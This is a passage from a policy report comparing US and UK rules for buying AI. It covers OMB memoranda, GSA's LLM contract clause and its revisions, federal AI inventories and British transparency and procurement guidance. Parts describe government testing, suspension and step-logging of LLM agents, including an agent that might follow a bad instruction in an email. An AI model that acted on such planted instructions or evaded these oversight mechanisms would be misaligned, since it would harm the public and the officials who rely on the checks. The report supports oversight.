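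Agencies also reclassified some systems. Of the uses that Brookings could match between the two years, 175 kept a high-risk label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses gained the label. According to FedScoop, agencies across the whole inventory listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. That is about one for every four uses they marked high-impact.

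Waivers are very rare by comparison. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* identified the Energy Department as one of the only agencies with a waiver in use. The waiver covers a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the department classes as not high-impact, so it is unclear why the tool needed one. The imbalance is unsurprising because reclassifying a system is much easier than waiving a practice, but it doesn't prove that any particular reclassification was wrong.

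FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the April 2026 deadline, and the answers varied widely:

| Agency | What it reported or published around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | One high-impact use; paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring and independent review unfinished |
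| State | Two remaining high-impact uses, with no information about an appeals process for either |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot products |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory and no reply |

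Agencies report most of this evidence themselves, and much of it is incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Outsiders can't tell from an empty field whether the agency skipped the safeguard or just didn't report it, and even a completed field may give them little information.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), was already using the face-recognition app Mobile Fortify, for example, when FedScoop reported in January 2026 that the app's impact assessment was unfinished. FedScoop later reported that DHS posted an updated inventory months after the April deadline. In the app's new entry, DHS states that ICE has "sufficient monitoring protocols" but gives no results or error rate, according to EconoTimes. DHS also states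 there that ICE doesn't own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which another DHS agency operates.

DHS classifies another ICE tool, ELITE, as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. ELITE extracts addresses from warrants and criminal records, and DHS argues that officers check each lead before acting on it. That could satisfy OPM's test if the checks are thorough, but the inventory doesn't show whether they are.

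Agencies leave some AI systems out of the public inventory. DHS's inspector general found 66 AI uses that the department had omitted without formal justification, EconoTimes reported. Court-released records show that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public list had 23, according to Lawfare. GAO also found that the Small Business Administration, which had reported no high-impact uses, had not consistently disclosed its AI uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*. The published count of 445 is therefore best read as a minimum.

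### Purchase B: the fraud model

OMB's list includes fraud detection in government services, so Purchase B is presumed high-impact. Payment stops as soon as a score passes the threshold, before anyone has looked at the claim. The score is the only basis for that delay, which would materially affect a family waiting for rent money. Purchase B is therefore high-impact even under the narrower "primary basis" wording, and the agency could not rebut the presumption by pointing out that an investigator makes the final decision on every suspicious claim.

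The agency would then proceed roughly as follows:

1. During planning, its team records that the system is high-impact and lists the main risks, including wrongly delayed payments and higher error rates for some groups.
2. It sets aside a sample of past claims before giving the supplier any records for training. If it hands over everything, it will have no old claims left for an independent test.
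3. The tender states that the use is high-impact and lists what the supplier must document, such as the training data, known weaknesses and test methods.
4. Officials test the competing products. Past records are an imperfect guide here, because they show fraud only where somebody looked for it, so investigators may need to check some low-scoring claims too.
5. The contract gives the agency regular access for testing and the information it needs for the impact assessment. The agency should also ask for notice before the supplier retrains the model or changes how it calculates scores.
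6. Before launch, the agency tests the finished system and completes the assessment. An independent colleague reviews it, and the responsible official signs to accept the risk.
7. Investigators learn what the score means and how often it is wrong. Claimants get a way to ask a person to review a delay as well as a refusal, since an appeals process that begins only after a refusal would not help someone whose payment is on hold.
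8. Once the system is live, the agency tracks false alarms and waiting times, collects feedback and lists the system in its inventory. If it can't keep up the required practices, it must switch off the scoring and choose claims for investigation some other way.

The agency could begin with a pilot in one region. Letting claimants opt out of a fraud check would be hard, but M-25-21 requires that option only "when possible".

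### Purchase C: when the chatbot qualifies

Purchase C is probably not high-impact at first, because answering staff questions about procedure and helping with drafts rarely determines anyone's rights. It could become high-impact without any technical change if caseworkers began to decide claims based on its answers.

The upgrade a year later makes the chatbot much more likely to count as high-impact. The classification depends on which records it can change and which messages it can send. If it only logs enquiries and confirms appointments, it may stay outside the category. If it can close a claim, mark a household as ineligible or send a refusal, its output is the basis for an action that affects access to benefits, and no person has approved that action. Changing records that the government marks as sensitive could also make it high-impact.

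M-25-21 treats a change in a system's function or context as a "significant modification" if it makes earlier evaluations misleading. Tests of how well the chatbot answers questions show little about whether it will alter the wrong case file, so the agency needs to determine again whether the use is high-impact before it connects the chatbot to the case system. If it is, the agency also needs new tests and an impact assessment.

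No new purchase takes place at that point, so there may be no tender or contract negotiation to prompt the review. The agency is much better off if it planned for the upgrade in the original tender and secured testing rights then. Otherwise it must negotiate with a vendor that already has the contract, or do without the upgrade.

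## What do US contracts for large language models add?

An LLM that drafts replies to routine letters may never be high-impact, because no decision depends on its output. Two federal rules can still apply to it. OMB's memorandum M-26-04 covers LLMs that agencies buy. GSA's contract clause 552.239-7001 covers purchases through GSA in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. Both depend on the type of model and require no assessment of how serious the use is. They mostly concern the model's output and the handling of government information, although the GSA clause also includes a few safety duties.

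### The "unbiased AI" principles

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set two "unbiased AI" principles for the LLMs agencies buy. On 11 December 2025, OMB issued M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which explains how to apply them (Vought, 2025).

Under the truth-seeking principle, an LLM must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires LLMs to be nonpartisan tools. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A developer might therefore be able to keep a contested instruction in its model by letting users read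 it.

M-26-04 applies to any LLM an agency procures, however the agency plans to use or modify it. Much like M-25-22, it excludes national security systems and AI that contractors use incidentally, but it does not exclude research or common commercial products. Vought tells agencies to request information about LLMs that vendors have integrated into other software. M-26-04 can therefore cover a word processor with a built-in LLM that M-25-22 excludes.

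Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to an LLM they obtain under a free, open-source licence, but they should still check it against the principles. They must consider whether to apply the requirements to LLMs they build and to other kinds of AI model. Where practicable, they must use the guidance to decide which documents to request for image and voice generators.

### What the vendor has to hand over

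Every solicitation for an LLM must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

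A large developer that already publishes such documents can easily meet this requirement. The card is the most useful of the four for safety, because it often describes risks and what the developer did about them. But M-26-04 does not specify any safety tests that the card must report.

An agency may ask for more if it needs to, especially when the public will use the LLM. It can ask for the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before a user's question), the content filters, and the methods and results of bias tests. It can also ask about any training done abroad and any changes the developer made to comply with a foreign government's rules. If the vendor didn't develop the model, the agency can ask what the vendor added to control the model's output. Vought mentions red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, but only as a way of finding bias.

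Many agencies buy LLMs through resellers or as part of a larger product. The vendor may then know little about how the developer trained the model, and the agency depends on the developer's willingness to help. OMB lets agencies take this into account. It also tells them to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

Agencies must include the requirements in any solicitation or order issued after 11 December 2025, including orders under older contracts. Where practicable, they should add the terms to existing LLM contracts, at the latest before exercising an option to extend. Contracts should make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. M-26-04 will expire on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

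### How GSA narrowed its clause

GSA published the first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) noted that the draft followed the government's public break with the AI developer Anthropic. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), the draft covered all kinds of AI, whether contractors delivered it or used it to perform a contract. Contractors would have had to disclose all of it within 30 days of the award and use only American AI systems.

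Two terms in the March draft concerned control of the model's behaviour. One gave the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". The other barred the system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or AI provider's discretionary policies. GSA added that this ban didn't require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. A vendor might therefore have had to remove a filter that blocked certain requests, but the draft was less clear about refusals the model had learned in training. Those refusals also come from a developer's policies, but retraining may be the only reliable way to remove them.

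GSA dropped both terms in June, according to Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) also reports that GSA removed the ban on refusals. Will's account of the October text doesn't mention either term returning. Developers can therefore generally keep their own limits on use, unless those limits conflict with another contract term.

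The June draft was also much narrower in other ways. GSA renamed the clause to refer to data within LLMs and limited it to LLMs that process government data. The draft exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products and LLM functions "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The law firm Venable (2026) doubted that the new name meant much, because many remaining terms still gave the government control over the system itself.

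The final text covers purchases of LLMs, chatbots, agentic systems and similar products in which LLM functionality is a material feature and government data enters or leaves the model. It also explicitly covers LLM-enabled document and productivity tools. GSA narrowed the clause overall between March and October, but it brought back some ordinary office software that the June draft would probably have exempted.

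| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | All AI systems, as the 2022 Act defines them | LLMs that process government data | LLM functions that are a material feature and handle government data |
| Common commercial products | Probably exempt through the 2022 Act's definition | Exempt | LLM-enabled document and productivity tools expressly covered |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Preference for systems under US control | Foreign-control terms, with exceptions for some open models |
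| Political content | Both "unbiased AI" principles | Both principles | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| Suspension by the government | Until performance problems are fixed | Until performance problems are fixed | At any time |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor responsible for all AI service providers | Duties pass down according to a company's role | Duties pass to subcontractors that do specified AI work and handle government data |

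### The final duties

The clause combines safety duties with rules about data, content and foreign control, so it helps to separate them:

| Duty or right | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Notice within seven calendar days of a material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints | Safety |
| Notice, within the same period, of a material change that increases bias or makes output less truthful | Content |
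| Government tests for safety | Safety |
| Government tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content" | Content |
| Government suspension of the LLM at any time | Safety, content or any other concern |
| Access to government data for cloud hosts, technical support and similar providers only as far as the contract requires | Data |
| Reasonable efforts to make factual answers accurate and objective | Content |
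| Notice to the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause | Enforcement of all the duties |

The seven-day notice also covers changes that degrade performance. This notice could be valuable because a developer can change a model overnight without changing the product's name or price. In the March draft, the seven days ran from when the contractor identified the change, so a warning could arrive after staff had started using the new version. A buyer needs time with both versions to compare them. The March draft required contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide access to a successor model for 30 days before a major replacement, or 15 days before a minor one. The final clause also combines notice with access to the successor and tests by the buyer. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends this structure for private contracts.

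The testing right fills a gap that GAO found in older contracts. A GSA buyer with the new clause can run automated assessments without negotiating for them, but doesn't have to test the LLM at all. The clause also lets officials test for "other factors determined by the Government", which could include dangerous behaviour that nobody expected at signing.

The data rules cover more than the documents that staff upload. GSA added a definition of "government usage context", which means records that exist because the government used the LLM and that either reveal how the government works or reasonably support a material inference about its non-public activities. Records can support such an inference together even if none does alone. For instance, one question to a chatbot about port inspections may reveal nothing, but a month of such questions could show where an agency plans to send its inspectors.

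In GSA's final notice, the 72-hour reporting period applies to material violations of the clause. The March draft applied the same period to confirmed or suspected security incidents. The final version doesn't create a general duty to report AI accidents. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice but the contractor has breached no term, the 72-hour requirement doesn't apply.

If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor may have to pay the cost of decommissioning the system (taking it out of service). The March draft set no upper limit. The final text caps the contractor's liability at 25% of the affected order, so for a $2 million order it would be at most $500,000. The agency would have to cover the rest.

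### Subcontractors and open models

The main contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the LLM. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause counts a company as a subcontractor if it supplies something for the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. The June draft instead attached duties to roles such as developer or operator. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use best efforts to vet and oversee its subcontractors. It must be able to prove this with attestations and records of its checks.

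This part of the clause was difficult to write because some companies publish models for anyone to download. Such a developer may have no contract with the government's supplier and may not know that the supplier uses its model. GSA eventually defined three kinds of open AI. A fully open model publishes its architecture, weights, code and training data. An open-weight model publishes the weights but not the corresponding training code and data. An open-LLM component is free, open-source software that forms part of an LLM.

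Contractors don't have to pass the terms on foreign origin, ownership or control down to suppliers for fully open models and open-LLM components. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models. The distinction makes some sense because outsiders can inspect how a developer trained a fully open model, but they can only test an open-weight model or examine its weights. But the developers of many popular "open" models publish only the weights, so the exception may help fewer companies than its name suggests.

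The data test makes this less strict in practice. If a contractor runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer never handles government data and so doesn't appear to be a subcontractor. If another company hosts the model, that company does handle the data and would presumably have to accept the foreign-control terms.

### Which contracts contain the clause

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a deviation that covers a whole category of purchases. GSA announced the final version on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington. Officials must use the clause in new contracts from that date. Will reports that contracting officers may decide whether to add it to contracts already in force. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comments will follow, but GSA has not given dates.

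GSA updates the terms of the Federal Supply Schedule through numbered "refreshes". It then sends existing vendors a mass modification (one amendment offered to every contract holder), which they have 60 days to accept. Jenner & Block explained this process when GSA planned to use it to introduce the March draft.

GSA planned to include the final clause in Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November 2026. It is unclear whether GSA met that date, and it had already delayed the previous refresh. Even if Refresh 34 was on time, vendors would have until about 5 January 2027 to accept the change. So in early December, an official can't assume that a schedule contract contains the clause and should check the contract or add the clause to the order.

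The clause also doesn't apply when an agency buys directly from a vendor instead of through GSA. M-26-04 still applies, but the agency has to write its own terms.

### What critics asked for

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the government, wanted GSA to withdraw the clause. Most of the other objections were narrower, and GSA accepted a fair number of them.

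Vendors were most successful on open models. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the duties for open-weight developers unworkable. ACT (2026), an association of small developers, wanted GSA to exclude open-source and open-weight developers that don't host services. GSA largely gave them what they wanted by making the duties depend on who handles government data, but the foreign-control terms still treat open-weight models less favourably.

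GSA also changed the data definitions. According to Alston & Bird, speakers at GSA's July listening session asked it to exclude system logs from the data the government would control, and to define usage context by a general test instead of examples. The final text excludes technical system-level information, and its test for usage context closely follows one that Tillipman proposed. The text also gives contractors better protection for material they developed independently of the contract.

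Vendors got less of what they wanted on scope. The software industry group BSA asked GSA to widen the exception for commercial products, but GSA instead brought document and productivity tools into scope. ACT wanted the duties to depend on how much government data the LLM processes and how sensitive it is. Under the test GSA adopted, they depend only on whether the LLM handles government data, so harmless meeting notes can trigger them. PSC also asked for a phased introduction, but contractors had only three weeks between the announcement and the effective date.

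Civil-liberties groups worried mainly about politics. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups jointly objected to the "unbiased AI" principles, which several vendors also opposed. GSA removed most of that language. Tillipman's reaction was "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*), and Anex-Ries expected the shorter version to do much less harm.

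Part of the problem remains, because contractors must still provide documents about the principles on request, and the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, told Will that people could interpret that phrase very differently. An official could use it to pressure a vendor whose model gives accurate answers that the administration dislikes. GSA could not have removed the principles entirely, because the executive order and M-26-04 still require agencies to apply them.

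The change from all AI to LLMs matters more to people affected by government decisions than data, cost and political control, which vendors and civil-liberties groups concentrated on. The March draft would have covered the fraud model in Purchase B, but the final clause doesn't, because the model scores claims rather than generating text. The eligibility calculator in Purchase D isn't an LLM either. These two rules therefore attach fewer duties to a model that can delay a family's benefits than to one that edits press releases.

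### Purchase A: the office suite

M-25-22 probably does not cover the office suite, because it is a common commercial product. The newer M-26-04 does, because the vendor has integrated an LLM into software that the agency is buying. The agency must therefore request the four basic documents, even though the assistant has no separate price.

If the department renews through GSA, the clause probably applies as well. The suite is a productivity tool with an LLM, and staff give the model government data whenever they ask it to summarise a document. The vendor could argue that the assistant isn't a material feature because people mostly use the suite for typing and email, but that argument is fairly weak if the assistant drafts whole letters and the vendor promotes it as a reason to renew. A feature can be material without being the product's main purpose, so this test is much easier to meet than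 the one in M-25-22.

The clause automatically drops out of the contract if the purchase doesn't require the LLM functions and the government neither uses them nor lets them process its data. A department whose administrator disables the assistant for everyone could therefore avoid the clause, but it would have to make sure the vendor didn't turn it back on in an update.

When the assistant is on, the department can test it, suspend it and expect notice if its safeguards weaken. The department should also check that the contract stops the vendor from training models on the department's documents, since the ban in M-25-22 may not apply. M-25-21 still governs any use of the summaries to decide claims.

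### Purchase C: the chatbot that becomes an agent

Purchase C falls under M-26-04 from the start, and under the GSA clause too if the agency buys it through GSA. The vendor has to obtain the acceptable use policy and model card from the frontier model's developer. If the agency asks for the fuller set of documents, the vendor should also disclose its own filters and instructions. If the developer hosts the model, it handles the agency's prompts and must accept the clause as a subcontractor.

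A year later, when the agency connects the chatbot to its case files and email, the clause still applies because it covers both chatbots and agentic systems. The agency can use its rights under the clause without first deciding whether the purchase has become high-impact. It can test whether the agent stays within limits on which records it may change, and can suspend the agent if it starts sending the wrong messages, though suspension won't recall messages already sent.

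The notice duty is less helpful here because it is meant for changes that weaken the model's safeguards. In this case, the underlying model stays the same, and the agency itself chose to give the chatbot new powers. If the vendor removes a step in which staff confirm each action, it may have to report this as a weaker behavioural constraint, but the agency would already know because it asked for the change. The vendor must also provide guidance and technical help where compliance with the clause depends on how the agency configures the LLM. That could help the agency set permissions, but it isn't a safety review of the whole arrangement.

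The agency should therefore add its own terms to the order. It could base them on the March draft, which required systems with agentic processes to summarise their intermediate steps and decisions in a form the government could inspect. Without such a record, an official who finds a wrongly closed case may not be able to tell whether the model misread the file, followed a bad instruction in an email or did what a staff member asked.

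## What counts as AI in UK public purchasing, and what follows?

The UK has no equivalent of M-25-22, and no single definition of AI determines which duties apply to a public purchase. Buyers work from a short policy note, a transparency standard for "algorithmic tools", several layers of guidance, and general laws on data, equality and procurement that apply whether or not the software is AI. Misclassifying a system therefore matters less than it does in the US, because most of the duties with legal force still apply. But few of those duties specify what an official should demand from a supplier before signing a contract.

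This changed little in 2026. By late November, the Cabinet Office had added one note on AI and national security to its *Procurement Policy Notes*, and none on testing or safety.

### Policy Note 017

The Cabinet Office's *PPN 017* (2025) is the closest Britain has to an AI purchasing rule. It covers central government departments, their executive agencies and non-departmental public bodies (public organisations that work at some distance from ministers). Other buyers, such as councils, may choose to follow it. It applies to procurements that began on or after 24 February 2025, while earlier ones come under its predecessor, *PPN 02/24 Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement*. The Cabinet Office updated the terminology to match the Procurement Act 2023 and stated that the policy had not changed.

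The note describes AI as a broad field that uses computers "to emulate the products of human intelligence" or to go beyond it. Read literally, this is as broad as the American statutory definition, so an official could not use it to decide which products count as AI. The note does not exclude common commercial products or rule-based software, and it has no high-risk category. This vagueness does less harm than it would in the US, because the note does not require any test, assessment or contract term for products classed as AI.

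PPN 017 offers three example questions that buyers can put in a tender. Procurement Pathway's *PPN 017 (PA 2023)*, the government's summary, describes them as optional. Two are alternative ways of asking whether the supplier used AI to write its bid and whether anyone checked the result for accuracy. The third asks whether the product or service offered uses AI or machine learning and, if so, how.

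The Cabinet Office worries about AI-written bids mainly because LLMs can invent plausible facts. It doesn't ban these bids, and it notes that AI may help suppliers compete for more contracts. Buyers should plan for more bids and clarification questions, and may need site visits or presentations to confirm that a supplier can do what it promises in its tender. They should also stop suppliers from training models on confidential tender documents.

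AI used to deliver the contract matters far more for safety. The note warns that AI increasingly turns up in services people don't think of as AI. For example, a department buying a video-conferencing system may be thinking about call quality and the number of users, but the supplier may include automatic transcription or live translation. The department then has to decide who may use the meeting records, and will probably want a term that bars the supplier from training models on them without written approval. This is close to Purchase A, but the note's approach is simpler than OMB's because the buyer can ask about the AI feature and write a term for it without deciding whether the whole product counts as AI.

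### Sanchez-Graells's objections

In *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, argues that the 2024 note asks for information that buyers can't properly use, and treats information they have a duty to assess as optional. The Cabinet Office carried the questions he criticised over into Note 017.

Officials would find it hard to act on answers to the questions about bid writing. If a supplier admits to using an LLM and the official therefore checks its bid more closely than the others, the supplier could complain of unequal treatment, since a person can write a misleading bid too. If the official does nothing with the answer, there was no point in asking. Suppliers also have an obvious reason not to disclose that they used an LLM. Sanchez-Graells would rather have buyers ask every bidder to confirm that its tender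 is true, and then use their existing power to exclude suppliers that mislead them.

Sanchez-Graells's complaint about the delivery question is stronger. The note says buyers should not score the answer or take it into account when assessing a tender. But a supplier's use of AI affects how well it will do the job, how much it will charge and what could go wrong, so he sees no meaningful way to keep it out of the evaluation. The note does let buyers write and score their own questions about AI, provided the tender documents explain how, and they can use the unscored answers to decide on contract terms. Experienced buyers can therefore avoid the problem, but a busy buyer who copies the example from the annex will have promised to ignore a bid's reliance on AI when choosing the winner.

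Sanchez-Graells also pointed out that the harder cases may be existing contracts in which a supplier starts using AI partway through. Bidders for new work have reason to mention AI, either to advertise it or to explain a low price, but a supplier that already has the contract doesn't. Note 017 still has no procedure for AI introduced during a contract.

### The transparency standard

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) requires more of departments. It began in 2022 as a voluntary way for public bodies to publish information about the algorithms they use, and the government made it compulsory for departments on 6 February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) gives the details.

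A department must publish a record for any algorithmic tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences a decision-making process with public effect. The influence is significant if the tool "meaningfully assists, supplements, or fully automates" the process, which includes scoring cases or sorting them into a queue. A process has public effect if it has a material effect on people or organisations, affects their rights, or helps decide who gets a benefit.

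This threshold is much lower than OMB's "principal basis" test. A tool that helps the official is in scope even if the official carefully checks its output.

The policy's examples show that whether a system needs a record depends on how it is used. Software that turns images into text doesn't need one if a department uses it to digitise an archive. The same software probably needs one if it reads paper application forms, because applicants could lose out if it misreads their handwriting. A chatbot on a government website is in scope, but a similar one for internal IT support isn't. Models that forecast demand for a service or inform broad policy are usually out of scope, since they don't affect decisions about particular people.

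"Algorithmic tool" is a deliberately broad term that covers statistical modelling and "complex algorithms" as well as AI. One example is QCOVID, the set of statistical models that the government used in February 2021 to add patients to its coronavirus shielding list. Another is a tool that calculates how complex a case is and assigns a caseworker accordingly. Programmers could write such a tool entirely by hand. The policy doesn't define "complex", so it's unclear how simple a program has to be to be excluded.

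### Who has to publish, and what they can leave out

All ministerial and non-ministerial departments must comply, as must executive agencies and non-departmental public bodies that provide public services or routinely deal with the public. The government first applied the requirement to the tax authority and 16 ministerial departments, including the Ministry of Defence, which also has its own AI rules. Bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act are exempt.

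The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages councils and the rest of the public sector to take part, although some do. Camden Council in London published a record for RentSense, which identifies tenants who are falling behind on rent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs the standard. When its *Response* to an information request listed the two policing records that existed at the time, police forces weren't required to take part either. The compulsory part of the standard therefore doesn't cover some of the public algorithms with the greatest power over people.

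The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* divides a record into two tiers. The upper tier is a short description in plain language. The lower tier gives the details, including who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into the decision, what human oversight exists, which data it uses, and what risks and impact assessments the department has identified. It also has fields for the supplier's name and role and for how the department bought the tool.

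Departments must produce a record once a tool reaches the pilot stage, whereas M-25-21 can exempt a limited pilot from its minimum practices. However, the record only describes the tool, so a department can comply fully with the standard by accurately describing a badly tested one.

The exemptions follow freedom of information law. Officials imagine that someone has requested the full record and leave out whatever they could lawfully refuse to release. They should normally replace sensitive details with a vaguer description, and withhold the whole record only when they could not disclose that the tool exists. Under the policy, they should take particular care with commercial confidentiality because so many tools come from outside suppliers. Companies that want to sell algorithms for use on the public "should be comfortable with this level of transparency", and buyers should tell them so in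 the tender, which is the standard's most direct effect on purchasing. A supplier that learns about the record only after signing has much less reason to cooperate.

### How the government enforces it

In *Government Departments* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Ian Murray describes the ATRS as a policy mandate, not a legal requirement. The government enforces it through spending controls, under which central officials approve large digital projects. Murray says that a team seeking money for an in-scope tool must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds.

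The instructions to officials are less strict. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) requires teams to explain how they will meet the commitment if central officials have rated the request as high-risk or given it a "control" rating. A team that answers "no" has to give reasons, but the answer "will not lead to an automatic rejection". A tool added free to software the department already owns may not need a spending request.

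Even so, linking the standard to spending seems to be the most useful thing the government has done for it, because officials then consider the standard before the purchase, when they can still ask the supplier for the information they will have to publish.

### How many tools have a record

Compliance was poor at first. In autumn 2023, the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits the government for Parliament, surveyed public bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government*. Of the 87 that replied, 37% had deployed AI, and most of the others were testing or planning it. The Public Accounts Committee (2025), a group of MPs that follows up the NAO's work, found only 33 published records in January 2025, almost a year after the standard became compulsory.

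The number of records then rose fairly quickly. Data in government's official blog post *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records by 8 May 2025, and Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports more than 70 around the end of that month. By August 2026, an unofficial count in Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* had reached 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each.

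Nobody can say what share of the tools in use this represents. Murray told Parliament in February 2026 that no central mechanism counts every AI tool in government. The Government Digital Service reports that, by the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March that year. It says this gives "a full picture" of algorithms in central government services, but that is too generous because the figure leaves out arm's-length bodies, which run many of those services, and any tools that departments adopted after March 2025 or failed to identify.

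Outsiders can't check the judgments about scope either. The American inventories, though incomplete, let critics see many of the systems that an agency considered harmless. A British department publishes information only about the tools it has decided are in scope, so the public can't tell if it has wrongly left one out.

### What the guidance asks of buyers

Two documents contain most of the practical advice. The *Guidelines for AI procurement*, which the government published in 2020 with the World Economic Forum, tell buyers to:

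- bring together a team from several disciplines
- assess the quality of their data before going to market
- start an impact assessment early and let it shape the tender
- describe the problem instead of specifying a product
- avoid opaque algorithms and dependence on one supplier
- plan for testing and support over the system's whole life

The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (February 2025) sets out ten principles for using AI of any kind. Officials should involve commercial colleagues from the start, keep meaningful human control at the right stages, have the skills they need and consider whether AI is the right tool.

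Much of this resembles M-25-22, but buyers can ignore it more easily. The government's playbook for digital purchases is the firmest of the general documents. Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance* says departments must "comply or explain", so an official who departs from the playbook should at least give a reason.

The guidance is also extensive and dates quickly. Sanchez-Graells noticed that the 2024 note recommended a document on generative AI together with the framework that had already replaced it. The updated note, Note 017, repeated the mistake. It still refers readers to that framework, although it was published a week after the AI Playbook superseded the framework on 10 February 2025. More guidance is coming, as the Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* promises clear central resources for teams that develop, buy or use AI.

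Buyers need expertise to apply these rules. The NAO warned in July 2026 that difficulty finding enough people with AI and specialist IT skills was a significant risk, according to Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI*. The government also moved its deadline for acting on the Public Accounts Committee's recommendation on AI procurement from January to September 2026, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that follows parliamentary papers.

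### Duties that don't depend on the label

Four sets of general rules apply to public purchases of software, and none of them requires anyone to decide whether the product is AI.

Data protection law requires an organisation to do an impact assessment before using personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. This includes systematic profiling that leads to significant decisions. If the organisation can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before starting. The buyer must do the assessment, but a supplier that handles the data on the buyer's behalf must help, and the contract must say so. This gives a British buyer a right to some of the information that an American agency has to negotiate for. The duty covers only risks from the use of personal data, so it doesn't apply to a dangerous system that uses none.

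The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions, with effect from February 2026. The new rules apply when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and no person was meaningfully involved in making it. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human step in. M-25-21 has no comparable duty to tell people. Previously, UK organisations could make such decisions only on a few narrow grounds. The Act keeps tight limits mainly for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, and otherwise relies on the safeguards. Because the rules don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, a department with a fairly active reviewer may owe the claimant none of these safeguards.

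Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies in Great Britain must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied this duty to purchased software, in a case that Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. The force had never tried to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the force, because a public body can't delegate the duty. A public buyer that accepts a supplier's secrecy about bias is therefore taking a legal risk, which may in practice be the strongest reason for a British official to insist on test results before signing.

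The Procurement Act 2023 governs how public bodies buy things, with rules on competition, equal treatment, public notices and changes to contracts. These rules are much the same for a fraud model as for a fleet of vans. *Procurement Compliance & Oversight* (Cabinet Office, 2026) explains that a Cabinet Office unit oversees compliance. The unit checks whether buyers followed the Act, but buyers can run a lawful competition and still end up with a bad model.

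Many AI purchases don't involve a competition. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) counts more than 280 such deals since Labour took office in July 2024. Using figures from a procurement data firm, the campaign group also found that the law did not require a tender for 60% of the contracts in the dataset. One reason is that the Act's full competition rules don't apply to small purchases. For a council, these include goods or services worth less than £207,720, a threshold that NWUPC's *PPN 023* confirms for 2026. Without a tender, a buyer has no rival bids to compare and has to raise Note 017's questions some other way.

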